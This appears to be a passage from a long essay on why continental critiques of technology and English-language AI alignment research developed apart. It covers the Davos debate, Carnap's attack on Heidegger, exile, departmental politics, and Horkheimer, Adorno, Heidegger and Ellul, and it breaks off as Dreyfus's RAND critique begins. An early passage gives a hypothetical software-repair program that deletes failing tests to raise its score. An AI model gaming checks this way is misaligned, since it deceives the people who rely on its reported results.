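# Why continental critiques of technology and English-language AI alignment developed apart

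## Two traditions of writing about dangerous technology

Continental philosophers of technology and AI alignment researchers both worry that the machines and methods people build for their own purposes may stop serving those purposes. Continental philosophy covers the German and French traditions after Kant, including phenomenology, which describes experience as people live it, and critical theory, which criticises societies and the ideas that hold them together. Philosophers in these traditions mostly argue by interpreting texts and history, and since the 1940s several have argued that modern technology escapes human purposes. Work on AI alignment began around 2000, mostly in English, among people who expected machines to outgrow their makers' control.

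The two groups seldom cite each other, which is odd given how similar their fears are. Someone could read one side's work for years and barely learn that the other existed. But the separation was never total. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who knew Heidegger's work deeply, was attacking the assumptions of AI research as early as 1965.

### The vocabulary of AI risk

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, or what is good. Suppose a company trains a program to repair software and scores it by the share of tests the repaired software passes. The program can raise its score by fixing the fault or by deleting the failing tests. If it deletes tests, it is misaligned, because it does what the score rewards rather than what the company wanted. The definition includes "or what is good" because a program that did what a swindler intended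 would be aligned with the swindler but not with what is good.

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed few people. The Black Death was not an existential catastrophe, because Europe recovered.

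Writers on AI often compare such risks with ordinary ones by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. A hazard with one chance in a thousand of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected loss of 0.001 × 8,000,000,000, or eight million lives. A disaster that will certainly kill one million people has an expected loss of one million, so by this measure the improbable hazard is eight times worse. Counting the generations that would never be born makes its expected loss far larger.

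### Two views of the car

None of those definitions contains a view about what technology is. The continental critics began with that question, and philosophers of technology commonly sort the answers into two groups. Instrumentalism is the view that technologies are neutral means and that only the ends they serve can be judged. Substantivism is the view that technology has its own character and direction and displaces other values.

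To an instrumentalist, a car can take a midwife to a birth or a thief away from a bank, and the driver deserves the praise or blame. If cars kill pedestrians, drivers should slow down and engineers should build better brakes. A substantivist looks at how cars change a town in ways no driver chose. Once most households own a car, the shops move out to the ring road, the bus loses its passengers and is then cut, and a family that would rather walk can no longer buy milk on foot. The street where children played becomes a traffic route with a measurable flow, and a child in it is an obstruction.

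Instrumentalists can fairly answer that councils approved the ring road and can dig it up. Substantivists will ask why councils so rarely do. Alignment researchers don't fit neatly into either group. Their usual remedy is to give the machine the right aims, which is instrumentalist in spirit, but a machine that might have the wrong aims is hardly a neutral tool.

### Davos, 1929

The two traditions neglected each other partly because of a division between analytic and continental philosophy that is older than the computer. English-speaking writers on AI took most of their philosophy from the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking universities and whose philosophers mostly argue by stating explicit premises and testing them with counterexamples. Analytic and continental philosophers could still meet for discussion around 1930, but by about 1960 they had largely stopped talking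 to one another.

In the spring of 1929, the Swiss, French and German governments sponsored a three-week university course in Davos, a Swiss mountain resort. Its main event was a public debate about how to read Kant between Ernst Cassirer, the leading neo-Kantian of the day, and Martin Heidegger, who had published *Being and Time* two years before. Rudolf Carnap, who would soon become a leading figure of logical positivism (also called logical empiricism), attended.

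Michael Friedman makes a good case in *Carnap, Cassirer, and Heidegger* (2002) that this dispute over Kant mattered a great deal. Kant had split the mind into a faculty that receives sensations and a faculty that thinks in concepts, and then had to explain how the two connect. The neo-Kantians, who had trained both Carnap and Heidegger, gave up Kant's idea that the receiving faculty has its own forms of space and time, which left only logic to make the connection. Carnap went further and made logic the foundation, using the new mathematical logic to try to show how the objects of knowledge could be built up step by step from raw experience. Heidegger claimed to find in Kant a common root of both faculties in temporality, the way human existence stretches through time. He concluded that logic derived from this deeper source and that reason could no longer serve as the foundation of metaphysics.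 Cassirer tried to keep a place for both science and the older layers of myth and language.

Friedman concedes that this account is incomplete, since Bertrand Russell influenced Carnap's theory of knowledge more than any neo-Kantian did, and Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, likewise had more influence on Heidegger. Surviving accounts also describe the mood at Davos as friendly. Truwant argues that Cassirer and Heidegger both wanted to help people find their bearings in the world but disagreed about what philosophy could contribute to that aim.

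### Carnap on "the nothing"

In *The Elimination of Metaphysics Through Logical Analysis of Language* (1932), Carnap attacked some sentences from a lecture Heidegger had published in 1929, including "The Nothing itself nothings." He argued step by step that they were meaningless rather than false.

"Rain is outside" and "Nothing is outside" are both good answers to the question "What is outside?", and they have the same grammar, but only "rain" refers to something. The second answer means that there is no thing which is outside, or in symbols ¬∃x Outside(x), and no part of that formula stands for a thing called nothing. One can go on to ask about the rain, but "What about this Nothing?" only looks like the same kind of question, and nobody could even write it in a properly built logical language. "The Nothing nothings" adds a verb that never had a meaning.

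Carnap considered a charitable reading in which Heidegger used "nothing" to name something felt in anxiety. He rejected it because the passage begins with the ordinary uses of "only" and "nothing else", and then asks about *this* nothing. He also pointed out that Heidegger knew he was in conflict with logic and welcomed it, writing that the idea of logic "dissolves in the whirl of a more basic questioning." The two men therefore agreed that the sentences broke the rules of logic but disagreed about whether that was an objection.

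Carnap's wider argument was harsher and has held up less well. He held that a sentence asserts only what someone could verify. If a man says that some things are "teavy" and others are not, but can't say how to tell them apart, he has said nothing, however strongly he feels it. Carnap thought that metaphysicians express an attitude to life, as musicians do, but present it as theory, and he called them "musicians without musical ability". He rejected ethical claims by the same test. If the test is sound, the complaint that technology displaces other values is meaningless, but so is the claim that human extinction would be bad. Writers on existential risk today depend on an analytic tradition that has dropped Carnap's test.

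Kienzler, in *Carnap's Conception of Philosophy*, counts the 1932 attack among the most popular and least typical works of Carnap, who preferred quiet technical work. The attack still became the symbol of the quarrel.

### Exile

Heidegger answered in lectures in 1935, after his audience had begun to emigrate. Cassirer left Germany in 1933, the year the Nazis took power. Carnap reached the University of Chicago in 1936, and Hans Reichenbach, another logical empiricist, went to Los Angeles in 1938. Their emigration left Heidegger, in Friedman's phrase, "virtually alone on the continent".

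Some continental philosophers also fled to the United States. The Frankfurt School, the mostly Jewish, left-wing circle of critical theorists around Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, moved its institute to Columbia University in New York. In 1941 Horkheimer and Adorno moved to Los Angeles, where Reichenbach also lived, and wrote their best-known criticism of modern reason there. Horkheimer had already published an attack on logical positivism in 1937. Distance explains only some of the estrangement, since these exiles lived in the same city. By the early 1950s Horkheimer and Adorno were back in Frankfurt, while Carnap and Reichenbach had stayed in the United States and trained American students.

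### The departments

Robert Hanna, in *The Analytic-Continental Divide, and How to Transcend It*, thinks the 1930s get too much of the blame for the split between analytic and continental philosophy. He notes that Carnap and Heidegger took each other seriously well into that decade, and that Gilbert Ryle, later the most influential philosopher in Oxford, was lecturing there on Husserl. Hanna dates the real break to after 1945 and attributes it to politics, a dispute over what the exact sciences meant for philosophy, and a struggle to control the big departments as an older generation retired. Hanna is a fierce critic of analytic philosophy, but other historians support him on the role of the departments.

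The death of R. G. Collingwood in 1943, at the age of 53, may have affected the course of British philosophy. Collingwood was an Oxford philosopher of history with close ties to Italian thought, and Ryle took over the chair he had held. In an essay excerpted in Daily Nous' *Collingwood and the Continental* (2019), the biographer Ray Monk regards the course British philosophy might have taken under Collingwood as one of the great what-ifs of intellectual history. At the end of the 1950s, Oxford philosophers and French phenomenologists met at Royaumont, near Paris, to mend relations, but Ryle used his paper to argue that the British approach was superior.

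In *American Divide*, Jonathan Strassfeld (2018) analysed the hiring and promotion of philosophers and concluded that the way American universities worked was decisive in creating the division between analytic and continental philosophy. According to *The Binary of American Philosophy*, a review of Strassfeld's later book in the Los Angeles Review of Books, "continental philosophy" first became a prominent foil when two émigrés reported on a 1953 congress in Brussels for American journals and portrayed the continentals as speculative mystics. Recruitment at elite universities during the post-war boom then reinforced this portrayal.

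Some of those universities did not want an analytic takeover. Verhaegh, who studied Princeton, Yale and Columbia between 1940 and 1970, found that senior philosophers there favoured "humanistic" candidates and held back the scientific philosophy that their students preferred. When these philosophers retired, deans and chairmen at first tried to balance the two approaches. Competition between universities, a shortage of graduates trained in modern logic and the rapid growth of higher education led them to give up on that balance. Control of journals also helped analytic philosophers, who took over *Mind* in about 1925 and *The Philosophical Review* in about 1948, and then largely shut out other kinds of work. These accounts differ on how deliberate the takeover was, but none explains it by one side refuting the other.

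### Heidegger and the Nazi Party

Heidegger joined the Nazi Party in May 1933, shortly after becoming rector of the University of Freiburg, and remained a member until 1945. Philosophers who had fled the regime considered this reason enough not to read him, and it made his hostility to logic seem worse than a philosophical mistake. Hanna lists Heidegger's Nazi membership first among the political causes of the split, alongside the Cold War, when the leading French phenomenologists, Jean-Paul Sartre and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, were close to the radical left, and Vienna Circle émigrés with socialist pasts had good reason to keep quiet in Senator McCarthy's America.

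Heidegger's Nazism does not explain the whole division. Carnap attacked his philosophy a year before Heidegger joined the party, and Heidegger's reputation rose after the war in France, which the Germans had occupied. His record gave English-speaking readers a respectable reason to ignore his work, which includes some of the most influential continental writing on technology. But it gave them no reason to ignore Adorno and the rest of the Frankfurt School, who were victims of the Nazis and despised Heidegger's philosophy, yet fared little better in analytic departments than he did.

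### One claim, argued twice

The difference in method is easiest to see with a single claim in view. Take the claim that the mechanical clock is not a neutral instrument. An analytic philosopher might defend it like this:

1. An instrument is neutral only if people who adopt it keep the ends they had before.
2. People who adopted the clock acquired a new end, punctuality.
3. Therefore the clock is not neutral.

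A critic then looks for a counterexample to the first premise. Someone who takes up the violin also acquires new ends, such as playing in tune, but nobody thinks the violin controls them. So the author revises the premise to say that an instrument is not neutral if it changes people's ends in ways they cannot refuse without unreasonable hardship. A violinist can stop playing, but a factory hand who ignores the clock loses the job. The revised argument is narrower, and the next critic can see which premise to challenge.

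A continental philosopher would probably start with history rather than a definition of "neutral". The essay might open in a monastery, where bells called the monks to prayer and an hour was longer in summer than in winter. The mechanical clock made all hours equal, so employers could buy time by the hour. English speakers still talk of spending, saving and wasting time. The philosopher would conclude that anyone who asks whether the clock is a neutral means of using time well already sees time as a stock to be used, and that this way of seeing came in with the clock. A critic would reply with a better history or a closer reading of the same sources.

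Alexander Prescott-Couch, an Oxford philosopher interviewed for Clearer Thinking's *The differences between analytic and continental philosophy* (2022), explains why continental writers may distrust the clarity of analytic writing. Familiar words feel clear because they carry the assumptions of their time, and a strange term or a poetic turn of phrase can break the habit of accepting those assumptions. But such language also makes it hard for readers to say exactly where they disagree. Analytic work is also easier to divide among many people, who each add a little to a shared question. Prescott-Couch counts effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good by evidence and calculation, as analytic, and many writers on AI risk have come from it.

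### Counting philosophers

The best-known figures on the balance between the traditions come from the PhilPapers surveys, in which philosophers report their views online. Hanna reports that roughly 80% of respondents identified as analytic in both 2009 and 2020, though that share depends on who was sampled.

For the first survey, reported in *What do philosophers believe?* (2014), David Bourget and David Chalmers wrote to 1,972 philosophers in 99 leading departments, and 931 completed it. Of the departments, 62 were in the United States and 18 in Britain. Only seven were in continental Europe, and the organisers had picked those partly for their strength in analytic philosophy. They also chose analytic questions, because they found that continental philosophy "does not lend itself easily to the survey format". They say the results are a poor guide to what philosophers in other traditions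 believe.

The 2020 survey went to a wider group of 7,685 people, made up of the regular staff of philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of the 1,785 who completed it, 1,430 (80%) called themselves analytic and 113 continental, and more than half worked in the United States. Specialists in particular philosophical traditions, including continental philosophy, replied at about half the rate expected from their numbers. The 80% figure therefore describes English-language philosophy, where it perhaps overstates the analytic share, and is very little guide to philosophy in Paris or Frankfurt. English-language philosophy is the right population for the neglect at issue here, because the writers on AI found their philosophers there.

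The surveys also show how far analytic philosophers have moved since 1932, when Carnap held that no value judgement could be a statement. In 2009, 56% of Bourget and Chalmers' respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts.

Shifts like that encourage the view that the division is artificial. Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher at the centre of the analytic tradition, asked in 1997 why people could not just be philosophers "without an adjective", as one can learn from Kant without becoming a Kantian. The English philosopher Bernard Williams held that the labels "analytic" and "continental" mark no difference of principle. They have a strong case, because "continental" covers post-structuralists and critical theorists who hardly read one another, and nobody has found a test that sorts every philosopher as expected.

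But departments still use these labels to plan courses, train doctoral students and advertise posts, and journals and conferences use them to indicate what kind of work they want. The distinction can therefore affect what people read even if it is philosophically empty. A graduate student who wanted to write on both Heidegger and expected value would have to think about which kind of job to apply for.

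## 1944–1954: Horkheimer and Adorno, Heidegger, and Ellul

Between 1944 and 1954, four men wrote the texts on technology that continental philosophers still return to. Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno signed the preface to *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in Los Angeles in May 1944 and circulated the book as a typescript before an Amsterdam publisher printed it in 1947. Martin Heidegger, then banned from teaching because of his Nazi past, gave lectures on technology to a private club in Bremen in December 1949. He published an expanded version of one of them in 1954 as *The Question Concerning Technology*. Jacques Ellul, a Protestant who taught in the law faculty at Bordeaux, published *La Technique* the same year.

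All four thought that asking only how to use technology well skips more basic questions, but they had incompatible reasons for thinking so. Their arguments also reached English-speaking readers late and out of their original order. Ellul's book appeared in English in 1964, *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in 1972 and Heidegger's essay in 1977. Only Horkheimer's *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) was originally published in English.

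### Reason without ends

Horkheimer wrote that an ordinary man, asked what reason is, will say that reasonable things are things that are obviously useful. Horkheimer called this kind of reason subjective reason, the ability to calculate probabilities and so match the right means to a given end. This is close to what writers on AI risk would later mean by intelligence. A traveller can use it to work out which train reaches Chicago by noon. But she can use it to decide whether to go only if the trip serves some further purpose, such as a job, and then the same question arises about the job.

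For Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists, reason existed in the world as well as in the mind, as an order that included human beings and their aims. Horkheimer called this objective reason. These philosophers could reason about ends by asking how far a life agreed with that order. They also calculated means, but they treated such calculation as only a small part of reason.

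Horkheimer explained the decline of objective reason by the success of criticism. In his view, the methods thinkers developed to destroy superstition worked equally well against belief in anything else nobody could observe. He used Voltaire as his example in *Reason Against Itself*, a lecture to the American Philosophical Association in Oregon in December 1946. Voltaire expected philosophy to put out the fires that superstition lights. He also held that God had given everyone a principle of reason, felt as justice and pity, as he gave feathers to the birds. Horkheimer thought these two positions were incompatible, because a test strict enough to rule out demons would also rule out an inborn principle of justice.

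Horkheimer did not write in numbered premises, but his account of instrumental reason, meaning reason that can only find means to ends it cannot judge, comes to this:

1. Reason establishes facts, calculates probabilities and draws inferences, and does nothing else.
2. None of these operations can show that justice is better in itself than oppression.
3. So reason can recommend justice only as a means to something else.
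4. That something else needs a recommendation too, and the series stops at an aim nobody has reasoned about, which in practice is the self-preservation of a person or a group.

Carnap, who rejected ethical claims because nobody could verify them, would have accepted the first three steps. Horkheimer accepted them only as a description of what modern people had come to believe, and he thought the belief was dangerous. In the age of free markets, he wrote, many people valued human rights as an instrument for controlling governments and keeping the peace. If powerful economic groups later found a dictatorship more useful, nobody could object in the name of reason, and one could only warn them that the plan might fail.

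An analytic reader will notice that the danger of a belief is not evidence that it is false. Bertrand Russell denied that ethical judgements have any property like truth but still called horrible things horrible, and Horkheimer praised him for having "the courage of inconsistency". Russell could have replied that a man can oppose torture with all his strength without thinking that his opposition reports a fact. The first premise has also lost much of its support among analytic philosophers, since over half of the respondents to Bourget and Chalmers's 2009 survey leaned towards the view that there are moral facts.

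Horkheimer admitted that he had no replacement for objective reason. "There is no intellectual way back," he told the philosophers in Oregon. He thought that people who revive religion or natural law because society needs them have already turned them into instruments, and that the masses would accept such revivals only through a kind of hypnosis. He asked philosophers only to reconstruct how objective reason had declined.

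### Odysseus and the oarsmen

Horkheimer and Adorno attempted that reconstruction together, starting their account long before Voltaire. They used "enlightenment" to mean the whole advance of thought by which people have tried to free themselves from fear of nature. *The Concept of Enlightenment*, the first chapter of their book, opens with Francis Bacon's promise that knowledge would make man the master of nature. But a master needs to know a thing only well enough to predict and use it. Horkheimer and Adorno compared him to a dictator, who knows people to the extent that he can manipulate them.

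Horkheimer and Adorno drew on Homer to explain why mastery of nature becomes mastery of people. Odysseus has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their death. He stops his crew's ears with wax, orders them to row with all their might, and has them tie him to the mast so that he can listen without steering for the rocks. The men know only that the song is dangerous, so when he signals to be released, they leave him tied.

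Horkheimer and Adorno read the story of Odysseus and the Sirens as a small model of society. People master nature by working together under orders, so controlling the sea requires controlling the oarsmen. The oarsmen, their ears plugged with wax, miss the song. Odysseus hears it but can't act on it because he is tied to the mast, and they compared him to someone sitting still at a concert. He has to master himself as well as his crew. They argued that in a modern economy the habit of calculation reaches everyone, and individuals come to see themselves as statistical elements, as successes or failures.

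Horkheimer and Adorno argued that this self-mastery defeats its own purpose, which is self-preservation. The self survives by suppressing the living creature it was meant to keep alive, so that "self-preservation destroys the very thing which is to be preserved". A clerk who gives up friends, music and sleep to advance his career, for example, may find at sixty that he has nothing to live for. Horkheimer and Adorno thought that civilisation as a whole had done the same. In "The Revolt of Nature", a later chapter of *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer added that exploitation without an aim set by reason has no limit. Someone who wants a house can stop building when it has a roof, but someone who wants power over nature in general never has a reason to stop.

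Horkheimer and Adorno's argument is weakest in the step from the claim that power over nature has gone together with domination of people to the claim that such power requires domination. Most of history resembles Homer's ship, with its master and rowers, but vaccination gave people power over smallpox and left them freer than before. Horkheimer and Adorno partly concede this, writing that each advance of civilisation renews both domination and the prospect of easing it, and that poverty was growing together with the capacity to abolish it for good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* identifies another step that needs support. Horkheimer and Adorno treated formal reasoning as instrumental because they equated it with making nature calculable, and then equated the calculable with the useful, although much of pure mathematics is calculable and useless.

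### Marcuse extends the critique, and Habermas answers it

Herbert Marcuse studied under Heidegger in Freiburg before he joined Horkheimer's institute, and he stayed in the United States after the war. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he applied the critique to rich democracies that kept their citizens quiet with comfort instead of terror. The existing economy satisfies the wants of a worker who owns a car and a television, so she has a reason to defend it, and anyone who opposes it looks unreasonable.

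Marcuse also went further than his colleagues in criticizing science. He argued that modern natural scientists treat nature as material to control before anyone has decided what to control it for, and that they have therefore supplied both the concepts and the tools for controlling people. He suggested that scientists in a free society might arrive at different concepts of nature and even establish different facts.

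Jürgen Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant, replied to Marcuse in *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968), written for Marcuse's seventieth birthday. He distinguished labour, in which people follow technical rules, from interaction, in which they follow norms that bind them because they recognise them in common. Breaking a technical rule leads to failure, while breaking a shared norm is a wrong. If a nurse gives too small a dose, the patient stays ill. If a nurse injects a patient who refused the drug, the nurse wrongs him even if the drug cures him, and improving the drug would not change that.

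Habermas rejected Marcuse's idea of a new science. He argued that technology extends what people already do with their hands, senses and brains when they act for a purpose, so a freer society could not have a different kind of technology. People can treat nature as a partner rather than an object, but that attitude belongs to interaction and cannot do practical work such as generating electricity. He also concluded that technical reason does harm when it spreads beyond labour, as when a government presents a choice about how people should live as a problem for experts.

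This also answers Horkheimer. If people can settle norms by giving one another reasons, without force, then the first premise of the argument against modern reason is false, and it can be rejected without appealing to Plato's cosmic order. This answer depends on a sharp distinction between the two kinds of action. Andrew Feenberg, a student of Marcuse's, objected in *Marcuse or Habermas* (1996) that technical designs have norms built into them. An assembly line that keeps workers too far apart to talk, for example, is a technical design that also settles who may speak to whom.

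In *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), Habermas charged, more damagingly, that if reason has become only an instrument of power, then so has the reasoning that led Horkheimer and Adorno to that conclusion, and nobody has grounds to believe it. He called this a performative contradiction, meaning that asserting the claim conflicts with its content. He also thought that they had neglected what modern reason had achieved in science, law, democracy and art.

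Horkheimer and Adorno had seen the difficulty. In their preface they state that freedom in society is inseparable from enlightened thinking, and they call this assumption a *petitio principii* (begging the question). They meant the critique to prepare "a positive concept of enlightenment". The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) argues that they succeeded, because on their account domination corrupted reason and not the reverse. openDemocracy's *It only needs all* answers Habermas differently, by treating the contradiction as intended. The Institute's reply is better, because an author who contradicts himself on purpose still has to explain which half to believe. But Horkheimer and Adorno only hinted at the positive concept they had promised, and Habermas's theory of interaction is best seen as an attempt to supply it.

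### The power station on the Rhine

Heidegger agreed with instrumentalists that the usual definition of technology, as a means to an end and a human activity, was correct, even for jet aircraft. But he denied that a correct definition was enough. Describing a cathedral as a stone building that keeps out the rain is also correct, but it misses what a cathedral is.

Heidegger asked what a means is. A means brings something about, so it is a kind of cause. Philosophers since Aristotle have counted four kinds, which Heidegger illustrated with a silver chalice. It owes its existence to the silver, the shape of a chalice, the sacrifice it serves and the silversmith. On his reading, the Greeks thought that these four together let the chalice appear, not that the smith forced an effect on the metal. Heidegger called this revealing, and he concluded that technology is fundamentally a way of revealing,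 in which things appear to people before anyone decides what to do with them. His reading of Aristotle is contentious. He denied that Aristotle had any notion of an efficient cause, though the *Physics* lists "the primary source of the change" among the causes and gives a father as an example.

Heidegger argued that modern technology reveals things differently from the smith's craft because it challenges nature to supply energy that people can extract and store. A windmill turns when the wind blows and stores no energy. Miners stockpile coal so that the sun's heat is available whenever a factory needs steam. An old wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine for centuries and left the river as it was, but a hydroelectric plant in the current makes the river part of the plant, as a supplier of water pressure. Heidegger contrasted this Rhine with the one in Friedrich Hölderlin's hymn "The Rhine".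 He granted that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, but only as a sight that the holiday industry orders up for tour groups.

Heidegger called whatever appears in this way standing-reserve (*Bestand*), meaning stock kept ready for someone to order. An airliner on the runway looks like an object, but it is standing-reserve because every part of it is ready for take-off. He called the way of revealing in which everything appears as standing-reserve enframing (*Gestell*, an everyday German word for a frame or a bookrack). Enframing is not a machine that someone invented. Heidegger placed it earlier than the machines because seventeenth-century physicists already treated nature as a system of forces they could calculate in advance, a century or more before engineers built power machinery.

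People come under enframing too. Heidegger noted that people already spoke of human resources and of a clinic's supply of patients. A forester may walk the same path as his grandfather, but the lumber industry now commands him, whether he knows it or not. The industry needs cellulose for paper, publishers need paper for magazines, and the magazines make public opinion available on demand. In *The Turning* (1962), another of the Bremen lectures, Heidegger argued that human beings now lend a hand to technology, which only seems to be a means under their control.

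More than lethal machines, Heidegger feared that people would take enframing for the only way things can appear, and so lose the ability to notice that it is one way among others. They would see themselves as lords of the earth while becoming standing-reserve themselves. But he also quoted two lines of Hölderlin in which the saving power grows where the danger is. He reasoned that enframing is still a way of revealing, and that revealing needs human beings. Anyone who sees this about technology has already stopped seeing everything only as standing-reserve. He hoped that art might help, because the Greeks had used one word, *techne*, for both craft and fine art.

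That offers little practical advice, but Heidegger gave more in a 1955 speech in his home town, Messkirch, where he recommended releasement (*Gelassenheit*). He meant accepting and using technical devices while refusing to let one's life revolve entirely around them. Someone who drives to work but keeps the car out of every other decision practises something like it, though that is hard for people who live where there are no buses.

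Heidegger's argument relies heavily on his examples, and some of them are unsound. Medieval millers dammed streams to make ponds, which stored energy for use on demand. He could reply that the miller did not see everything in this way, but then the contrast between old and modern devices proves less than he wanted. A more serious objection concerns the sentence "Agriculture is now the mechanized food industry." In the Bremen lecture, Heidegger had gone on to call this industry the same in essence as the production of corpses in gas chambers, a comparison he cut before publishing the essay. His approach leads readily to that comparison, because someone who asks only how things appear will find the same answer for a combine harvester and a death camp.

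### Ellul and the one best means

Ellul wrote as a sociologist describing facts rather than asking how things appear. His subject was technique, which is broader than machines. He used the term for all the methods, in every field of human activity, that people arrive at by reasoning and choose for their efficiency at the current stage of development. Frank Elwell's *The Sociology of Technique* (2026) ties the term to the goals of organisations, where technique is easiest to see, but Ellul's definition also covers filing systems, propaganda, athletic training and child-rearing.

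People have always used methods, and Ellul called even chipping a flint a technical operation. He argued that the modern phenomenon begins when people consciously compare methods and look everywhere for the one best means. In older societies, technique stayed local and changed slowly, and a craftsman made up for a poor tool with skill instead of replacing it. In modern societies, he argued, nothing restrains it. Ellul described modern technique by six characteristics.

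Ellul called the first of these automatism. He argued that once people have measured two methods and found one more efficient, they have nothing left to choose, just as nobody chooses whether four is greater than three. In surgery, for example, once an operation that used to be impossible becomes possible, surgeons perform it without choosing whether to.

Ellul used the term "self-augmentation" to mean that technique grows with hardly any decisive human intervention. Thousands of anonymous workers make small improvements, and each new method makes others possible, as the internal combustion engine led to the car and the submarine. The possible combinations of methods multiply faster than the methods do. Once the conditions are in place, almost anyone who works on a problem will solve it, so no genius is needed. Ellul's two laws of this growth are that it is irreversible in a given civilisation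 and that it proceeds geometrically.

Monism is Ellul's claim that technique forms a single whole, so nobody can take the good parts and leave the bad. For example, everyone wants the police to catch criminals, but to be sure of catching them, the police must know what every citizen is doing. Ellul argued that perfecting police methods therefore tends to turn the nation into a concentration camp, even without a wicked government that intends it. He rejected the instrumentalists' distinction between a technique and its use because he thought a technique is already a way of using things.

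Ellul used the English textile industry to illustrate how one technique makes another necessary. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster, so they ran short of yarn. James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny, which produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and Edmund Cartwright then built a power loom. Each machine created an imbalance that only another machine could correct. Large factories later needed methods of organisation, finance and transport, and the crowds who worked in them needed town planning and organised amusement.

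Ellul also called technique universal, by which he meant that it spreads to every country, whatever its culture, and to every part of life. He found it even in sport, where people supposedly escape from work. Coaches break down an athlete's movements, time them and train the body as if tuning an engine.

The last characteristic, autonomy, sums up the others. Autonomous technique develops by its own rules and is no longer governed by human choice, whether political, economic or moral. Ellul's example was Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who timed factory workers with a stopwatch and treated the plant as a closed organism and an end in itself. Taylor's calculations left out what the plant made and whether anyone should want it. Ellul conceded that technique must obey physical and biological laws, but he thought no other laws constrained it.

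Ellul's argument rests on automatism, which is most open to attack in the comparison with three and four. Four is greater than three because both numbers lie on one scale. A surgical operation that adds two years of life and much pain has to be judged on at least two scales, and somebody has to decide how to weigh them. Ellul could answer that modern institutions settle this by counting what they can measure and ignoring the rest, which is often true. But that is still a choice, and other people might make it differently. Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and in 1978 its voters decided by a narrow majority never to switch it on. This is evidence against the idea that no one can refuse a technology, though one case does not overturn a claim about a whole civilisation.

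### One dam, three explanations

The four men would disagree about Heidegger's example of a dam. Horkheimer and Adorno would ask who ordered it, who owns the electricity and who poured the concrete. In their view, the engineers mastered the river by putting labourers under command, but the same electricity could end much drudgery in a society that did not use it to keep people in their places. They would trace the trouble to a long history of domination, which people created and might be able to end.

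Heidegger would think it reasonable to ask who owns a technology, but he would say the problem starts earlier, in the disclosure of being. By this he means how things, such as a river, can appear to people at all, which a change of ownership doesn't alter. A workers' cooperative could own the dam on the Rhine, share the electricity equally and still see the river only as a source of water pressure. Adorno thought Heidegger's talk of being was worse than useless, because it shifted blame from owners and officials to a destiny for which nobody could be held responsible.

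Ellul agreed with Heidegger that ownership matters less than Marxists think, though Heidegger would have found his reason shallow. In Ellul's account, Soviet and American planners compare the same costs and build the same dam. The dam then needs a grid, the grid needs a planning office, and the office needs statisticians. Ellul was describing a sociological process, so evidence can count against his account. A country that regularly rejected efficient methods for moral reasons, and continued to do so, would be strong evidence against it.

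Evidence could also bear on Horkheimer and Adorno's view to some extent. If a society without domination kept advanced technology and used it gently, they would be right and Ellul wrong, but no such society has existed to test this. It is hard to think of any event that would count against Heidegger's claim, which is about the conditions under which events appear as one thing or another. His defenders think this shows that he was asking a deeper question, while readers with training like Carnap's took it as a reason to stop reading him.

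### Nostalgia and fate

Critics have accused all four of longing for an older world. The charge fits Heidegger best, since he uses a windmill, a wooden bridge and a peasant sowing grain as good examples, and a power station and an airliner as bad ones. He answered that to think through what the Greeks first thought is not "the absurd wish to revive what is past". Horkheimer and Adorno could answer the charge more easily, because they attacked the conservative critics of mass culture by name and wrote that at stake was "not conservation of the past but the fulfillment of past hopes". In their book, even the Homeric ship is a place of forced labour. Ellul wrote in a foreword for American readers that nobody could get rid of technique, and that the task was to transcend it by an act of freedom.

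The more serious charge against Horkheimer and Adorno is determinism. William Leiss, a former student of Marcuse's, quotes Horkheimer's claim that the madness of modern times began with the first man who looked at the world as prey. If that diagnosis is right, Leiss remarks, the madness is incurable and people may as well stop worrying about it. Some of Horkheimer and Adorno's sentences deserve this criticism. But they also wrote, in the same chapter as the Sirens, that the apparent necessity "is not conclusive". They blamed a social context that makes people blind, not technology as such. They argued that company chairmen make conscious decisions and that only their subjects mistake the results for fate. This makes Horkheimer and Adorno the least deterministic of the four, at least when they write about the present rather than prehistory.

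Heidegger denied that enframing is "a fate that compels". He thought that rebelling helplessly against technology, or cursing it as the devil's work, was as blind as pushing on with it. But he held that human activity can never directly counter the danger, and that human beings do not control how things reveal themselves. In his view, people are free to notice their situation and wait attentively for it to change, which gives engineers little guidance on what to do.

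In reply, Ellul did not deny that individuals act freely, but he argued that their free acts don't show up when one studies a whole society. Similarly, an insurer can predict how many drivers will crash next year without holding that any one of them is bound to. He listed three things that would prove his forecast wrong: a war that destroyed the technical world, an intervention by God, or enough people seeing the threat and resolving to upset the course of things. The last condition makes the book a warning rather than a proof, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that technique has escaped human choice. Ellul told his American readers that the first act of freedom is to become aware of the necessity, but wrote that he did not yet know how to transcend technique after that.

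## 1965–1997: Continental critique enters AI research

In August 1964, Hubert Dreyfus gave an informal talk on artificial intelligence at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. RAND had hired him to evaluate the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field. Brey (2001) reports that RAND found him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. Paul Armer, who brought him in, expected an impartial critic, but Dreyfus gave him a paper comparing AI research with alchemy. The Wikipedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* recounts that Armer delayed the paper but decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason to suppress it.

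Dreyfus's critique was harder for an engineer to ignore than what Heidegger or Horkheimer wrote about technology, because Dreyfus used philosophy to predict which programs would fail.

### The undefended rook

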